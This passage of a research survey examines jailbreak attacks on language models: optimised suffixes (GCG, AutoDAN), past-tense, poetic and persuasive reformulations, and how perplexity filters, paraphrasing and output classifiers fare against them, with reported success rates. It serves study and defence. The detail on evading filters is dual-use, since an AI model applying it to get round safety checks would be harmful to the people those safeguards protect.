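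Refusal therefore generalises unevenly. Earlier studies found that safety training in English carries over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that this is because a model represents the same idea similarly in each language, whereas it has to represent tenses differently. They did not test this explanation by examining any model's internal representations, but they did show that a model can refuse a direct request and then answer the same request after a small change in grammar.

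The same pattern has since appeared in image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found that past-tense requests succeeded more often than future-tense ones on three of them, including GPT-Image-2. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the abstract reports success rates of 67 to 100 percent, while the rates in one results table average 62 percent.

### Building a readable attack from nothing

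In all these attacks, a person chose the strategy. AutoDAN (Zhu) starts with no strategy at all. It has the same target as GCG, but it adds one token at a time and scores each candidate on two things:

total = w × attack loss + fluency loss

The attack loss is −log p(target opening | prompt so far, candidate). The fluency loss is −log p(candidate | prompt so far), so it is low when the candidate is a natural next word. The weight w sets how much the attack loss counts in the total, and a lower total is better.

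Take again the harmless aim of making a model begin its answer to "What is the capital of France?" with "Ahoy". With invented figures, the scores for the next token might be:

| Candidate | Attack loss | Fluency loss | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sailor | 3.9 | 12.0 | 15.9 | 51.0 |
| harbour | 5.3 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 66.0 |
| Answer | 5.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 53.5 |
| Please | 6.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 | 69.5 |

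With a high weight, the optimiser picks "sailor", as GCG did. With a low weight, it picks "Answer" and moves on to the next token. Natural continuations include "in", "with" and "like", and a few tokens later the prompt may read "Answer like a pirate". The optimiser arrives at role-play without being programmed to, because "Answer like a" is ordinary English and "pirate" makes "Ahoy" more likely.

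The balance between the two scores adjusts automatically. The attack loss determines the choice when many words would sound natural, because their fluency losses are similar, but the fluency loss determines it when grammar allows only one or two words. The search then picks randomly among the leading candidates, with better ones more likely to be chosen, so different runs produce different prompts.

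Like GCG, AutoDAN (Zhu) shortlists tokens before it calculates exact scores, but it bases the shortlist on fluency as well as the gradient. The version of GCG with a fluency penalty applied the penalty only to the final choice, when few readable tokens were left. When Zhu and colleagues removed fluency from the shortlisting step, the perplexity of the suffixes rose above 100. With fluency included, suffixes made on Vicuna 7B had an average perplexity of 12, low enough to pass a perplexity filter, and worked on 88 percent of new requests.

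### Do its strategies mark real gaps?

Zhu and colleagues sorted the strategies in these suffixes into two groups. Some suffixes moved the request into a fictional city, a foreign language or a piece of computer code, which the researchers linked to mismatched generalization. Others added many instructions about format, style or books to imitate, which they linked to competing objectives. If a search that uses no information about jailbreaks finds the same strategies people use, those strategies seem to reflect real weaknesses in safety training.

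But the search drew on human writing indirectly, because its fluency score comes from a language model trained on a great deal of it. The score favors words that usually come next. People often follow a request with "in the style of" or "using only", so a search for fluent text will tend to produce such phrases whether or not they weaken refusal. Results from Vicuna are especially hard to interpret because its developers trained it on conversations shared by ChatGPT users, some of which may have contained jailbreaks.

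When Zhu and colleagues removed the attack loss from either stage, the success rate fell almost to zero, so fluency alone isn't enough. But they did not report what the resulting suffixes contained. If suffixes written without the attack loss shift the setting and specify formats as often as those written with it, then the strategies come from the language model, and the attack loss only selects the versions that work.

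GCG has no fluency score, yet the unreadable suffixes it made for Vicuna contain words such as "tutorial", "format", "bullet" and "summary". A preference for natural English can't explain those words. They may appear because talk of format does weaken refusal, or just because they make the target opening more likely, since that opening introduces what the request asks for, often a tutorial or a list. Zhu and colleagues print only three of these suffixes, too few to show which explanation is right.

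Their labels also make some of the readable suffixes sound more like deliberate strategies than they are. The one set in a fictional city includes a reminder that encouraging illegal activity is not allowed, then asks for a more harmless location. A person planning a role-play attack would be unlikely to add either, and nobody has shown which part of the suffix makes the attack succeed.

AutoDAN (Zhu) had to give up much of its readability on Llama 2, a harder target. Its most successful suffixes there had an average perplexity of 769 and worked on 35 percent of new requests, while more readable ones worked on about 11 percent. Zeng and colleagues used persuasion to get harmful answers from the same model on 92 percent of requests, though with many attempts and a separate prompt for each request. AutoDAN's search missed readable attacks that existed, so the strategies it finds can't be treated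 as a full list of a model's weaknesses.

The best evidence that the gaps are real comes from attacks that people designed and tested directly. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34 percent of requests when asked to answer in an unusual data format. They chose this attack without using a fluency score. AutoDAN (Zhu) shows that an optimiser can reach similar strategies without instructions, but not that these strategies are the most important ones.

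### What still works

Newer models resist most of the fixed tricks that worked in 2023. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified it as a success. The fixed methods included a DAN-style persona, encyclopedia framing, and ciphers such as Base64. The table gives success rates in percent.

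| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17 | 0.04 | not tested |
| Persuasion, one attempt | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| PAIR | 7.7 | 4.7 (partial run) | not tested |
| TAP | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

The remaining attacks change their wording for each request. They usually succeeded within one or two refinements, so a long search added little. Fixed templates are easier to train against because everyone who uses one sends nearly the same text. Even so, the results don't show steady progress, since Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst.

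The models differed most in how often persuasion worked on them. Some models declined to reply at all more often than others, but when Franco counted only the prompts that got a reply, TAP's success rates were similar, at 10.1, 9.7 and 12.1 percent, while persuasion's were 3.1, 0.7 and 9.5 percent. The gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may be partly due to the prompts, because a newer attacking model wrote those used on Fable 5.1. Still, *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) also finds that models differ in which principles of persuasion work on them. A defence tuned to one model's weaknesses may not suit another.

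Putting a harmful request in a new style can also get models to answer what they would otherwise refuse. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into verse and sent each prompt once to 25 models from nine providers, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Twenty handwritten poems succeeded 62 percent of the time on average. To check that this didn't depend on a poet's skill, they had a language model turn 1,200 benchmark requests into verse, and these succeeded about 43 percent of the time. The paper gives different figures for the improvement over prose, up to eighteenfold in the abstract and up to threefold in the introduction.

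Bisconti and colleagues conclude that style alone can defeat safety training, which would be another case of mismatched generalization. But their poems don't isolate style. The handwritten ones express the request through metaphor and imagery, and the model that wrote the rest was given five of these as examples. A metaphor can hide what someone is asking for, so the models being tested may have failed to recognise some requests as harmful, rather than recognising them and failing to refuse. Requests that are plain except for rhyme would be a better test.

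Some attacks that still work look much like legitimate requests. *ADVERSA* (2026) had an attacking model hold five conversations with each of three models. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in two of them, both on the first turn. The attacker presented one request as graduate-level research and the other as a test of a network under load. The research framing also worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 complied once, on the second turn, after the attacker changed its framing. Fifteen conversations are too few to rank the models. This kind of attack is hard to train away because real researchers and network engineers explain their requests in the same terms, so a model that refused every request framed this way would refuse theirs too.

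## Can perplexity filters stop either kind?

A perplexity filter scores how unpredictable each prompt is before it reaches the chatbot and rejects any that score above a threshold. It should catch GCG suffixes, which are thousands of times less predictable than ordinary writing, but probably not role-play prompts or questions in the past tense. Experiments mostly confirm this, though some gibberish gets through and filters also reject a lot of harmless text.

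### How the filters work

The simplest filter measures the perplexity of the whole prompt. Because perplexity is an average, a long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short stretch of nonsense. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, and then a 20-token suffix in which each token has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The ordinary part has a perplexity of 10 and the suffix has a perplexity of 100,000. For the whole prompt,

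perplexity = exp( (180 × 2.303 + 20 × 11.513) / 200 ) = exp(3.22) ≈ 25

Zhu and colleagues report a median perplexity of 126 for real user prompts, so a filter strict enough to reject this prompt would also reject most harmless ones.

The same suffix is much easier to catch after a short request. With 20 ordinary tokens before it, the whole prompt has a perplexity of 1,000. Researchers usually test GCG on single-sentence requests, which makes whole-prompt filters look more effective than they would be on longer prompts. *LatentBreak* (2025) discusses an attack with a template of about 500 tokens and a suffix of about 25. With the probabilities used above, the whole prompt would have a perplexity of about 16.

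A windowed filter measures the perplexity of short runs of tokens separately and rejects the prompt if any run's perplexity is too high. In the example, a window that falls on the suffix has a perplexity of 100,000 however long the rest of the prompt is. But every window adds another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary window in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and windows are independent, the filter will reject nearly 10 percent of innocent prompts that contain 100 windows.

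The length of the window also matters. If one token has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the tokens around it each have a probability of 0.1, a two-token window containing the rare token has a perplexity of 1,000, while a ten-token window has a perplexity of about 25. Short windows therefore react to every rare word, while long ones can average out the high perplexity of a short suffix. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* avoids a fixed window by evaluating each token together with its neighbours.

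These filters need a language model to supply the probabilities. Many use the chatbot itself, which takes little extra computation because it calculates the probabilities anyway. But *LatentBreak* finds that suffixes are much harder to detect with some models' probabilities than with others'.

An n-gram filter uses counts from a large body of text instead. The simplest useful version counts pairs of adjacent tokens, or bigrams:

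p(next token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token

If "capital" occurs 1,000 times in the text and "capital of" occurs 400 times, then "of" has a probability of 0.4 after "capital". The filter calculates perplexity from these probabilities. It gives pairs that never occur in the text a small probability, because a probability of zero would make the perplexity infinite. Anyone can look up which pairs raised a prompt's perplexity. But a bigram filter ignores everything before the previous token, so it can't detect whether a sentence makes sense.

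### Plain GCG and innocent prompts

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG to make 1,407 prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90 percent were above 1,000, and all the ones they considered real attacks were above 200. They excluded prompts whose suffix was still GCG's starting string, a row of 20 exclamation marks. These scored below 18, even though the string is meaningless, because GPT-2 can easily predict another exclamation mark after the first few.

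They also measured about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Most scored far lower than the GCG prompts, but a few scored ten times higher. The high-scoring prompts tended to be single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237, but the typo in "This film is goodd" raises it to 1,045. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would reject only the sentence with the typo.

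Alon and Kamfonas reduced these false alarms by training a small classifier on both perplexity and length. Length helps because a GCG prompt contains a full request as well as a suffix, while innocent prompts with very high perplexity are usually short. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test set and, judging by its published scores, raised no more than about two false alarms among some 26,000 ordinary prompts. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

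Jain and colleagues tested filters on five open chatbots, using each chatbot to measure perplexity. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their benchmark, so that the filters would block these requests only if an attack raised their perplexity. The filter that measured the whole prompt let through 1 percent of GCG prompts on one model and none on the other four, and the one that measured ten-token windows let through none on any model.

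Jain and colleagues ran the filters on ordinary instructions to measure false alarms. The whole-prompt filter rejected 6 percent on average and the windowed filter 9 percent, though the windowed rate ranged from 2 percent on ChatGLM to 16 percent on Guanaco. They call losing one in ten innocent queries "untenable" and suggest sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

Because attacks are rare, a filter with a 10 percent false-alarm rate would flag mostly harmless prompts. If 100 of every million prompts are GCG attacks and the filter catches them all, it will also flag about 100,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flag in a thousand will be an attack. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about one flag in eleven would be an attack.

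Even when the average rate is that low, it can vary widely between users. The bigram filter of Boreiko and colleagues, set to that rate, rejected most plain requests in Finnish but none in Chinese, although its corpus was nominally English. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference, and the way the tokeniser splits each script may be part of the reason. A filter that rejects no plain requests in Chinese may also miss nonsense written in Chinese characters.

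### Readable attacks

AutoDAN (Zhu) undermined the hope, common in 2023, that filters would stop optimised prompts while developers blocked handwritten ones as they appeared.

Zhu and colleagues used Vicuna 13B to measure the perplexity of the suffix alone. This favours the defender, since the start of the suffix would not be marked for a real filter, and surrounding text could dilute the suffix's effect on the score. They set the threshold at 884, high enough to pass 90 percent of their sample of real user prompts. The table shows results for suffixes made on Vicuna 7B, each optimised on 25 requests and tested on 25 others.

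| Attack on Vicuna 7B | Average suffix perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | – | 4% | 4% |
| GCG | 287,884 | 96% | 0% |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 1,143 | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | 12 | 88% | 88% |

The filter stopped GCG completely but had no effect on AutoDAN. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because AutoDAN's suffixes are more predictable than most of what people write. The filter would have to reject more than 90 percent of ordinary prompts to bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60 percent.

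AutoDAN also passed the filter on Guanaco 7B and Pythia 12B, succeeding on 89 and 96 percent of new requests, respectively. The Pythia figure means little, since that model answered 84 percent of the harmful requests without any suffix.

Recent fluent attacks get through just as easily. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) calibrates a filter separately for each of four open models, setting the threshold to reject the tenth of 5,000 real user requests with the highest perplexity. The thresholds range from 245 to 536, while the attack prompts have average perplexities between 44 and 105. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) also reports that its fluent prompts remain effective against a model with a perplexity filter.

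*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests a perplexity detector at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts. The detector flagged none of them, although 346 of the attempts succeeded. The paper treats this as a mistake in deployment rather than a flaw in the detector, whose designers had said it would not work on prompts written by people. That is fair, but an operator who installs a perplexity filter as a general defence against jailbreaks will still be unprotected against the readable ones.

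Perplexity filters show the same split against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) finds that a perplexity filter works extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text.

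Some adversarial prompts fall between readable and gibberish, with text that is fairly natural but still unusual enough for a perplexity filter to flag. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) compares two ways of generating adversarial prompts. One produces strings of characters from several scripts, and the other produces more natural text. A filter that flagged 1 percent of real user prompts caught all the strings and about two-thirds of the more natural prompts.

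### Gibberish that gets through

Filters catch GCG's suffixes because their perplexity is extremely high, but some gibberish has lower perplexity. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* describes suffixes that are as meaningless as GCG's but contain many formatting tokens. Language models assign these tokens higher probability, so the suffixes are better at escaping a perplexity filter.

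*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) tested three kinds of suffix on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters: GCG suffixes, random characters, and suffixes from a search that mostly favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The filter rejected a prompt if the perplexity of the whole prompt was above 1,000, the threshold Alon and Kamfonas had found best for a filter that uses perplexity alone. Each attack had up to eight tries per request, and a judge model counted only answers that complied and stayed on topic.

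| Suffix | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% |
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% |
| Mostly low-perplexity text | 76.9% | 76.0% |

The filter nearly eliminated GCG but let random characters through. Random strings are also unreadable, but their perplexity in these tests was typically around 870, compared with tens of thousands or more for GCG's suffixes. Prompts with random characters could still succeed because every prompt in the comparison also ended with the beginning of an agreeing reply. In single tries, that opening succeeded 35 percent of the time by itself, 35 percent with a GCG suffix, and 33 percent with random characters, so the GCG suffix that the filter removed was contributing little on average.

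The model used to measure perplexity also mattered. When Li and Liu used GPT-2 instead of a newer model, GCG still succeeded on 13.9 percent of requests.

These attacks took no account of the filter. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test. Jain and colleagues built one by adding a fluency penalty to GCG. At the largest penalty that left the attack at all effective, its prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20 percent passed the windowed one. Shorter suffixes did better. About half obtained an answer, and about a third passed the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues concluded that evading a perplexity filter was hard even for an attacker who knew everything about it. They added that better optimisers might make it easier, and AutoDAN (Zhu) did so later that year.

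To make the defender's task as simple as possible, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, fine-tuned three small models never to write the word "purple", which made failures unambiguous. They then added defences on the input. A whole-prompt perplexity filter stopped every plain GCG suffix. Against an adaptive attack that exploited dilution, the defence held on 24 percent of prompts for Llama 2 Chat, 7 percent for Vicuna and none for a version of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions.

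Almost all the adaptive prompts had lower perplexity than any natural prompt in the test, so a classifier could have learned to flag text that was too predictable. Kim and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack. An attacker could respond by aiming for the middle of the normal range, but a windowed filter might still find the suffix. The experiment shows that whole-prompt averages are easy to defeat, as the arithmetic already suggests, since ordinary text dilutes the suffix's effect on the average. It doesn't show how well local measurements would have done.

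### Attacks under the same threshold

Attacks are hard to compare when each paper measures perplexity with a different model. Boreiko and colleagues designed their bigram filter as a common standard. They counted token pairs in a trillion tokens of text and applied the filter to windows of eight tokens, so a prompt gets the same score whichever chatbot it targets.

They then ran five attacks on ten models. Unmodified GCG succeeded about 1 percent of the time with the filter in place. They adapted each attack to search for prompts that would pass the filter, and compared the attacks again.

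| Adapted attack | Where its wording comes from | Average success under the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random token changes, plus a handwritten template | 82% |
| GCG | Token swaps shortlisted with gradients | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | Evolved versions of human-written prompts | 19% |
| PAIR | Prompts written by another language model | 13% |
| BEAST | The model's own predictions of the next token | 10% |

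Adapting GCG to the filter raised its success rate from about 1 to 24 percent, so the near-perfect results against plain GCG overstated the protection a filter gives. Boreiko and colleagues also find that attacks succeed less often on modern safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported, and that attacks which search over tokens do much better than those in which a language model writes the prompt.

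PAIR and BEAST produce the most natural text and come last, but this comparison doesn't show that fluency weakens attacks, because a prompt can pass the filter without being fluent. Every adjacent pair of words in "as well as the end of time to see you are not the same way" is common in English, but the whole is nonsense. The filter also allows some rare pairs in a window of eight tokens if the others are common enough. Boreiko and colleagues found that successful attacks used many rare pairs, some of which never appear in the researchers' text and some of which are typical of Reddit posts or computer code.

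The suffixes that pass are still unreadable. Their perplexity under Llama 2 is about 56,000, far above the threshold of any ordinary filter based on a language model. GCG and PRS produced suffixes with more familiar bigrams, but these were no easier to read. PAIR's prompts were already fluent, so the filter constrained them little, and their low success rate probably reflects how well the ten models resist that style of attack. All five attacks face the same upper limit on bigram perplexity, but prompts within that limit can still differ in fluency.

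PRS used a handwritten template and GCG in its usual form did not, so the gap between 82 and 24 percent could come from the template, the search or the combination. PRS is best described as a mixture of a readable attack and a gibberish one, so we can't tell from its score which kind is stronger.

A fair test would fix the template and the optimiser and vary only the suffix's fluency, as measured by a good language model. Some existing results come close to this. On Vicuna, before filtering, AutoDAN (Zhu) matched the success rate of fluency-penalised GCG with far more readable suffixes, and its rate was only eight percentage points below that of unconstrained GCG. The search method therefore matters as well as fluency.

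Requiring fluency reduced AutoDAN's success more on Llama 2, but persuasive prompts did well against that model. The reduction seems to come from optimising for two goals at once, and a writer who starts with a strategy may avoid it.

### Rewriting the prompt

Other defences change the prompt instead of scoring it. Gibberish suffixes often stop working if a few tokens change, and these defences rely on that. Ordinary requests are more robust, because different wording can carry the same meaning.

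Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the target model. The paraphrase usually restated the request and dropped the suffix. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 79 to 5 percent, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. On Guanaco, it fell from 96 to 33 percent, close to that model's rate of 31 percent without an attack. On Alpaca, it fell only from 96 to 88 percent, because removing the suffix doesn't make a model refuse, and Alpaca already answered 95 percent of harmful requests without one.

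Paraphrasing also changes what innocent users asked. Scores on a test of answer quality fell by about 10 percent, and by 15 percent for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and the chatbot, which received that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information.

A gentler method leaves the wording alone and splits some tokens into smaller pieces, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This cut GCG's success rate from 79 to 52 percent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 percent on Guanaco, but made no difference on a third model, Falcon. It also made Vicuna answer more plain harmful requests, 11 percent instead of 6. Jain and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches models to refuse normally tokenised requests, and that this refusal carries over only partly when the same text is tokenised differently, which is another small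 case of mismatched generalization.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes characters at random in each, and combines the results. The changes are meant to break a gibberish suffix in most copies while leaving the request intelligible. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* tests it with ten copies and 20 percent of the characters changed in each.

A readable attack should survive these defences better, because its strategy lies in its meaning, which the defences try to preserve. For example, a good paraphrase of a request set in a novel keeps the fictional setting. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) supports this for SmoothLLM, which was largely ineffective against the paper's fluent prompts. Paraphrasing is less predictable because the model doing it sometimes refuses to rewrite a harmful request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in some of Jain's tests. It could also refuse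 to rewrite a readable attack if it recognised the purpose.

Attackers who know about the paraphraser can also get gibberish through it. In tests by Kim and colleagues, paraphrasing stopped nearly all plain GCG suffixes, but against adaptive attacks it held on only 10 to 38 percent of prompts. Jain and colleagues found that an optimiser with full access to the paraphraser could make it reproduce a ten-token string exactly. They expected this to be much harder for an attacker who couldn't inspect the paraphrasing model.

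### Checking the answer instead

A defence that checks the model's answer doesn't have to detect the attack. Li and Liu applied Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify harmful content, to the answers in their tests. Attack success rates fell from 64.7 to 8.5 percent for GCG, from 54.4 to 6.1 percent for random characters and from 76.9 to 17.5 percent for their own suffixes. The filter blocked similar shares of answers for all three, which makes sense because harmful answers look much the same whichever kind of prompt produced them.

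Adding the perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate to 1 percent or less but barely changed the rate for the low-perplexity suffixes. Their remaining advantage came partly from the fact that the eight suffixes tended to fail on different requests, so when one failed, another often worked.

Filters on answers need a good definition of harm, which is much harder to specify than a ban on one word. When Kim and colleagues used Perspective API, a tool that rates toxicity, to reject answers on a standard reading-comprehension test, performance didn't change. But the HarmBench classifier, which researchers use to judge jailbreaks, rejected 64 percent of Llama 2 Chat's answers to the same harmless questions.

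## Do gibberish suffixes mean anything to the model?

A GCG suffix looks like noise to people, but it may mean something to a language model, which has learned from huge amounts of code, markup and foreign text. Researchers have defended two views. One is input-space brittleness, on which a working suffix is just a strange input that happens to make the model comply. The other is that the suffix contains patterns that people can't see but that the model learned from ordinary text and uses all the time. The experiments so far suggest that many gibberish strings do carry some ordinary meaning, but it is much less clear that this meaning is what stops the model from refusing.

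### Patterns that people can't see

The second view comes from work on image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the fact that standard training rewards a classifier only for accuracy. The classifier will therefore use any pattern that predicts the label, however faint. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each image x. If the label y is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when

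average of y × f(x) > 0

and robust when the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to each image:

average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose an image classifier's labels are +1 and −1, and a feature that tracks the shape of an animal's ears takes the same two values. It matches the label on 80 percent of images, so the average of feature times label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Small changes to the pixels can make it mismatch on another 10 percent, which lowers the average to 0.4. A second feature tracks a faint texture and matches the label on 95 percent of images, for an average of 0.9, but small changes can make it mismatch on every image, which lowers the average to −1. Training for accuracy favours the texture, and an attacker can then alter it to fool the classifier.

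To find out whether real classifiers rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered images very slightly so that a standard classifier assigned each one a randomly chosen label. They then gave each image that label, so to a person the collection looked like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the second could have learned almost nothing from them.

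Not every adversarial example contains useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built some that don't. A classifier can't learn much from those, and they don't transfer between models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also challenges the argument, by looking beyond classifiers that learn from labelled images. So we can't tell from the image research whether a GCG suffix contains useful features.

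The hidden features in this argument are fragile by definition, so a suffix that stops working after a small change could still contain one. A predictable effect on something other than the attack would be better evidence that it does.

### Fragile strings

The best-known evidence for brittleness comes from *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024), which used GCG to write whole prompts of 20 tokens, with no readable request in them, to make Llama 2 and Vicuna reproduce an exact sentence. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70 percent of the working prompts fail. The paper's introduction gives a stronger figure, with fewer than 20 percent surviving the removal of one token. Changing two or more tokens made over 90 percent fail, and deleting the punctuation made 97 percent fail.

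Exact reproduction is a strict test, though. Even an ordinary prompt like "Repeat this sentence: the cat sat on the mat" would fail it if someone deleted "cat". A damaged prompt can fail this test and still push a model towards nearly the same answer.

A gentler measure comes from Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*. They searched for unreadable strings that have the same effect as an ordinary prompt, and found that these "evil twins" often work on other models too. They measured how far a twin falls short of the original as

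difference = average of [ log p(answer | original) − log p(answer | twin) ]

taken over answers that the model gives to the original prompt. A difference of zero means that the two prompts produce the same answers with the same probabilities.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) deleted tokens one at a time and used this measure to see how much each contributed. A single token, often a punctuation mark, usually mattered far more than the rest, most of which had little effect. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern. The paper cites *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), which found that optimised prompts contain filler tokens that hardly affect the output, which depends heavily on the last token.

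These results are compatible with Cherepanova and Zou's, because a small shift in probabilities can change one word of the output and prevent an exact match. Several earlier studies found optimised prompts more sensitive to edits than natural ones, so the difference is probably real, but the exact-match figures make it look larger than it is.

Melamed and colleagues also found that, in the two models whose training text they could examine, optimised prompts used rarer tokens than ordinary prompts did. This fits the brittleness view, since a model is trained less on rare tokens and may respond to them erratically. This limited training may also explain why the search picks them, if poorly trained tokens produce a stronger signal for it to follow.

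A simple classifier could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a handful of the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads). But this is weak evidence that the model treats gibberish as meaningless, because a classifier could presumably distinguish French prompts from English ones in the same way.

Melamed and colleagues expected gibberish prompts to depend on these distinctive activations more than ordinary prompts do, and tested this by setting those activations to zero. In most layers, the output changed about as much for ordinary prompts as for gibberish ones. The fragility of gibberish prompts to token edits therefore doesn't seem to come from a special dependence on a few internal features. But the models they tested had at most 3 billion parameters, and the gibberish prompts were designed to imitate ordinary prompts, not to overcome refusals.

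### Does safety training cover nonsense?

Cherepanova and Zou took their 800 target sentences from four sources, one of them a collection of toxic text. The toxic sentences were the easiest to obtain, although they had expected safety training to make them harder. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B. The last two columns show a typical probability for each token of the target sentence, calculated from the losses they report.

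| Target sentences | Exact match with gibberish | Token probability after gibberish | Token probability after "Repeat this sentence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 40% | 55% | 15% |
| News headlines | 29% | 44% | 15% |
| Company emails | 20% | 36% | 10% |
| Toxic text | 55% | 62% | 8% |

They conclude that safety training may not apply to inputs so unlike normal text. The success rates alone are poor evidence for this, because the toxic sentences were also among the most predictable, and it is easier to make a model produce predictable text. When the targets were strings of random tokens, the search succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

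The token probabilities are better evidence. When asked in plain English to repeat sentences, Llama 2 was least likely to produce the toxic ones, as we'd expect after safety training, but after gibberish it was most likely to produce them. The sentences were the same in both tests, so their predictability can't explain why the order reversed. The 13B version of Llama 2 showed the same reversal.

Still, these prompts are pure nonsense, so they contain nothing to refuse. Safety training doesn't work on them, but that doesn't explain why it also stops working on a readable harmful request when nonsense follows it.

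Other kinds of fine-tuning do affect what gibberish can produce. Cherepanova and Zou used gibberish prompts to try to extract 60 facts about Harry Potter from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the books. They succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent on the original model. That training had made the model less likely to produce sentences stating those facts. Safety training may do less of this, and mainly change how a model responds to requests it recognises.

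### Scraps of meaning

The same experiments also found signs of structure in the prompts. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", which never appeared in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title", so the search had found words associated with the source of the text. On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and prompts with more of these tokens weren't significantly more successful. Overall, the sequence of tokens was closer to random than to natural language.

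One failed prompt was meant to produce a sentence about an album called *Moskva* by a Russian pop group, but produced one about an album called *Moskva* by a different Russian band. The prompt contained "Mosk", "Russian" and "Studio", so the model seems to have picked up the topic and filled in the rest. Such a near miss would be surprising if the string had worked only through some accident of the model's arithmetic. Not every failure was so close, and a prompt for a sentence about a mortgage produced an article about cleaning services.

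Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, built gibberish that was supposed to carry a message. For each short passage, they searched for a garbled version from which two models could reconstruct the original. In symbols, they looked for the string x that maximises

sum over models and instructions of log p(original passage | x, instruction to reconstruct it)

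Duan and colleagues then gave the garbled passages to five other models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of passages described things that don't exist, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The other consisted of easy maths problems. For comparison, they also tested each search's starting string, which was the original passage with its words shuffled and exclamation marks inserted.

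| Average accuracy on the five other models | Original passage | Garbled by the search | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 98% | 80% | 54% |
| Easy maths | 88% | 54% | 27% |

The models could clearly extract a lot of information from text that looks like a corrupted file, but much of it came from original words that remained in the text. In one published example, a garbled sentence about a company's share price still contains "stock", "Inc.", "20%" and the company's name, so a careful human reader could also answer a question about it. When Duan and colleagues kept the original words out of the search, the results were much worse.

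The evidence for anything beyond keywords is therefore the gain of about 26 points over the shuffled version in each test. Part of that gain may still come from word order, because the search can move words back to where they help. In the share-price example, many of the words are close to their original order.

The questions also helped the models. Duan and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of a garbled passage and the original, and found that the two became much more similar once the model reached the relevant words of the question. The model seems to infer what the passage probably said partly from the question.

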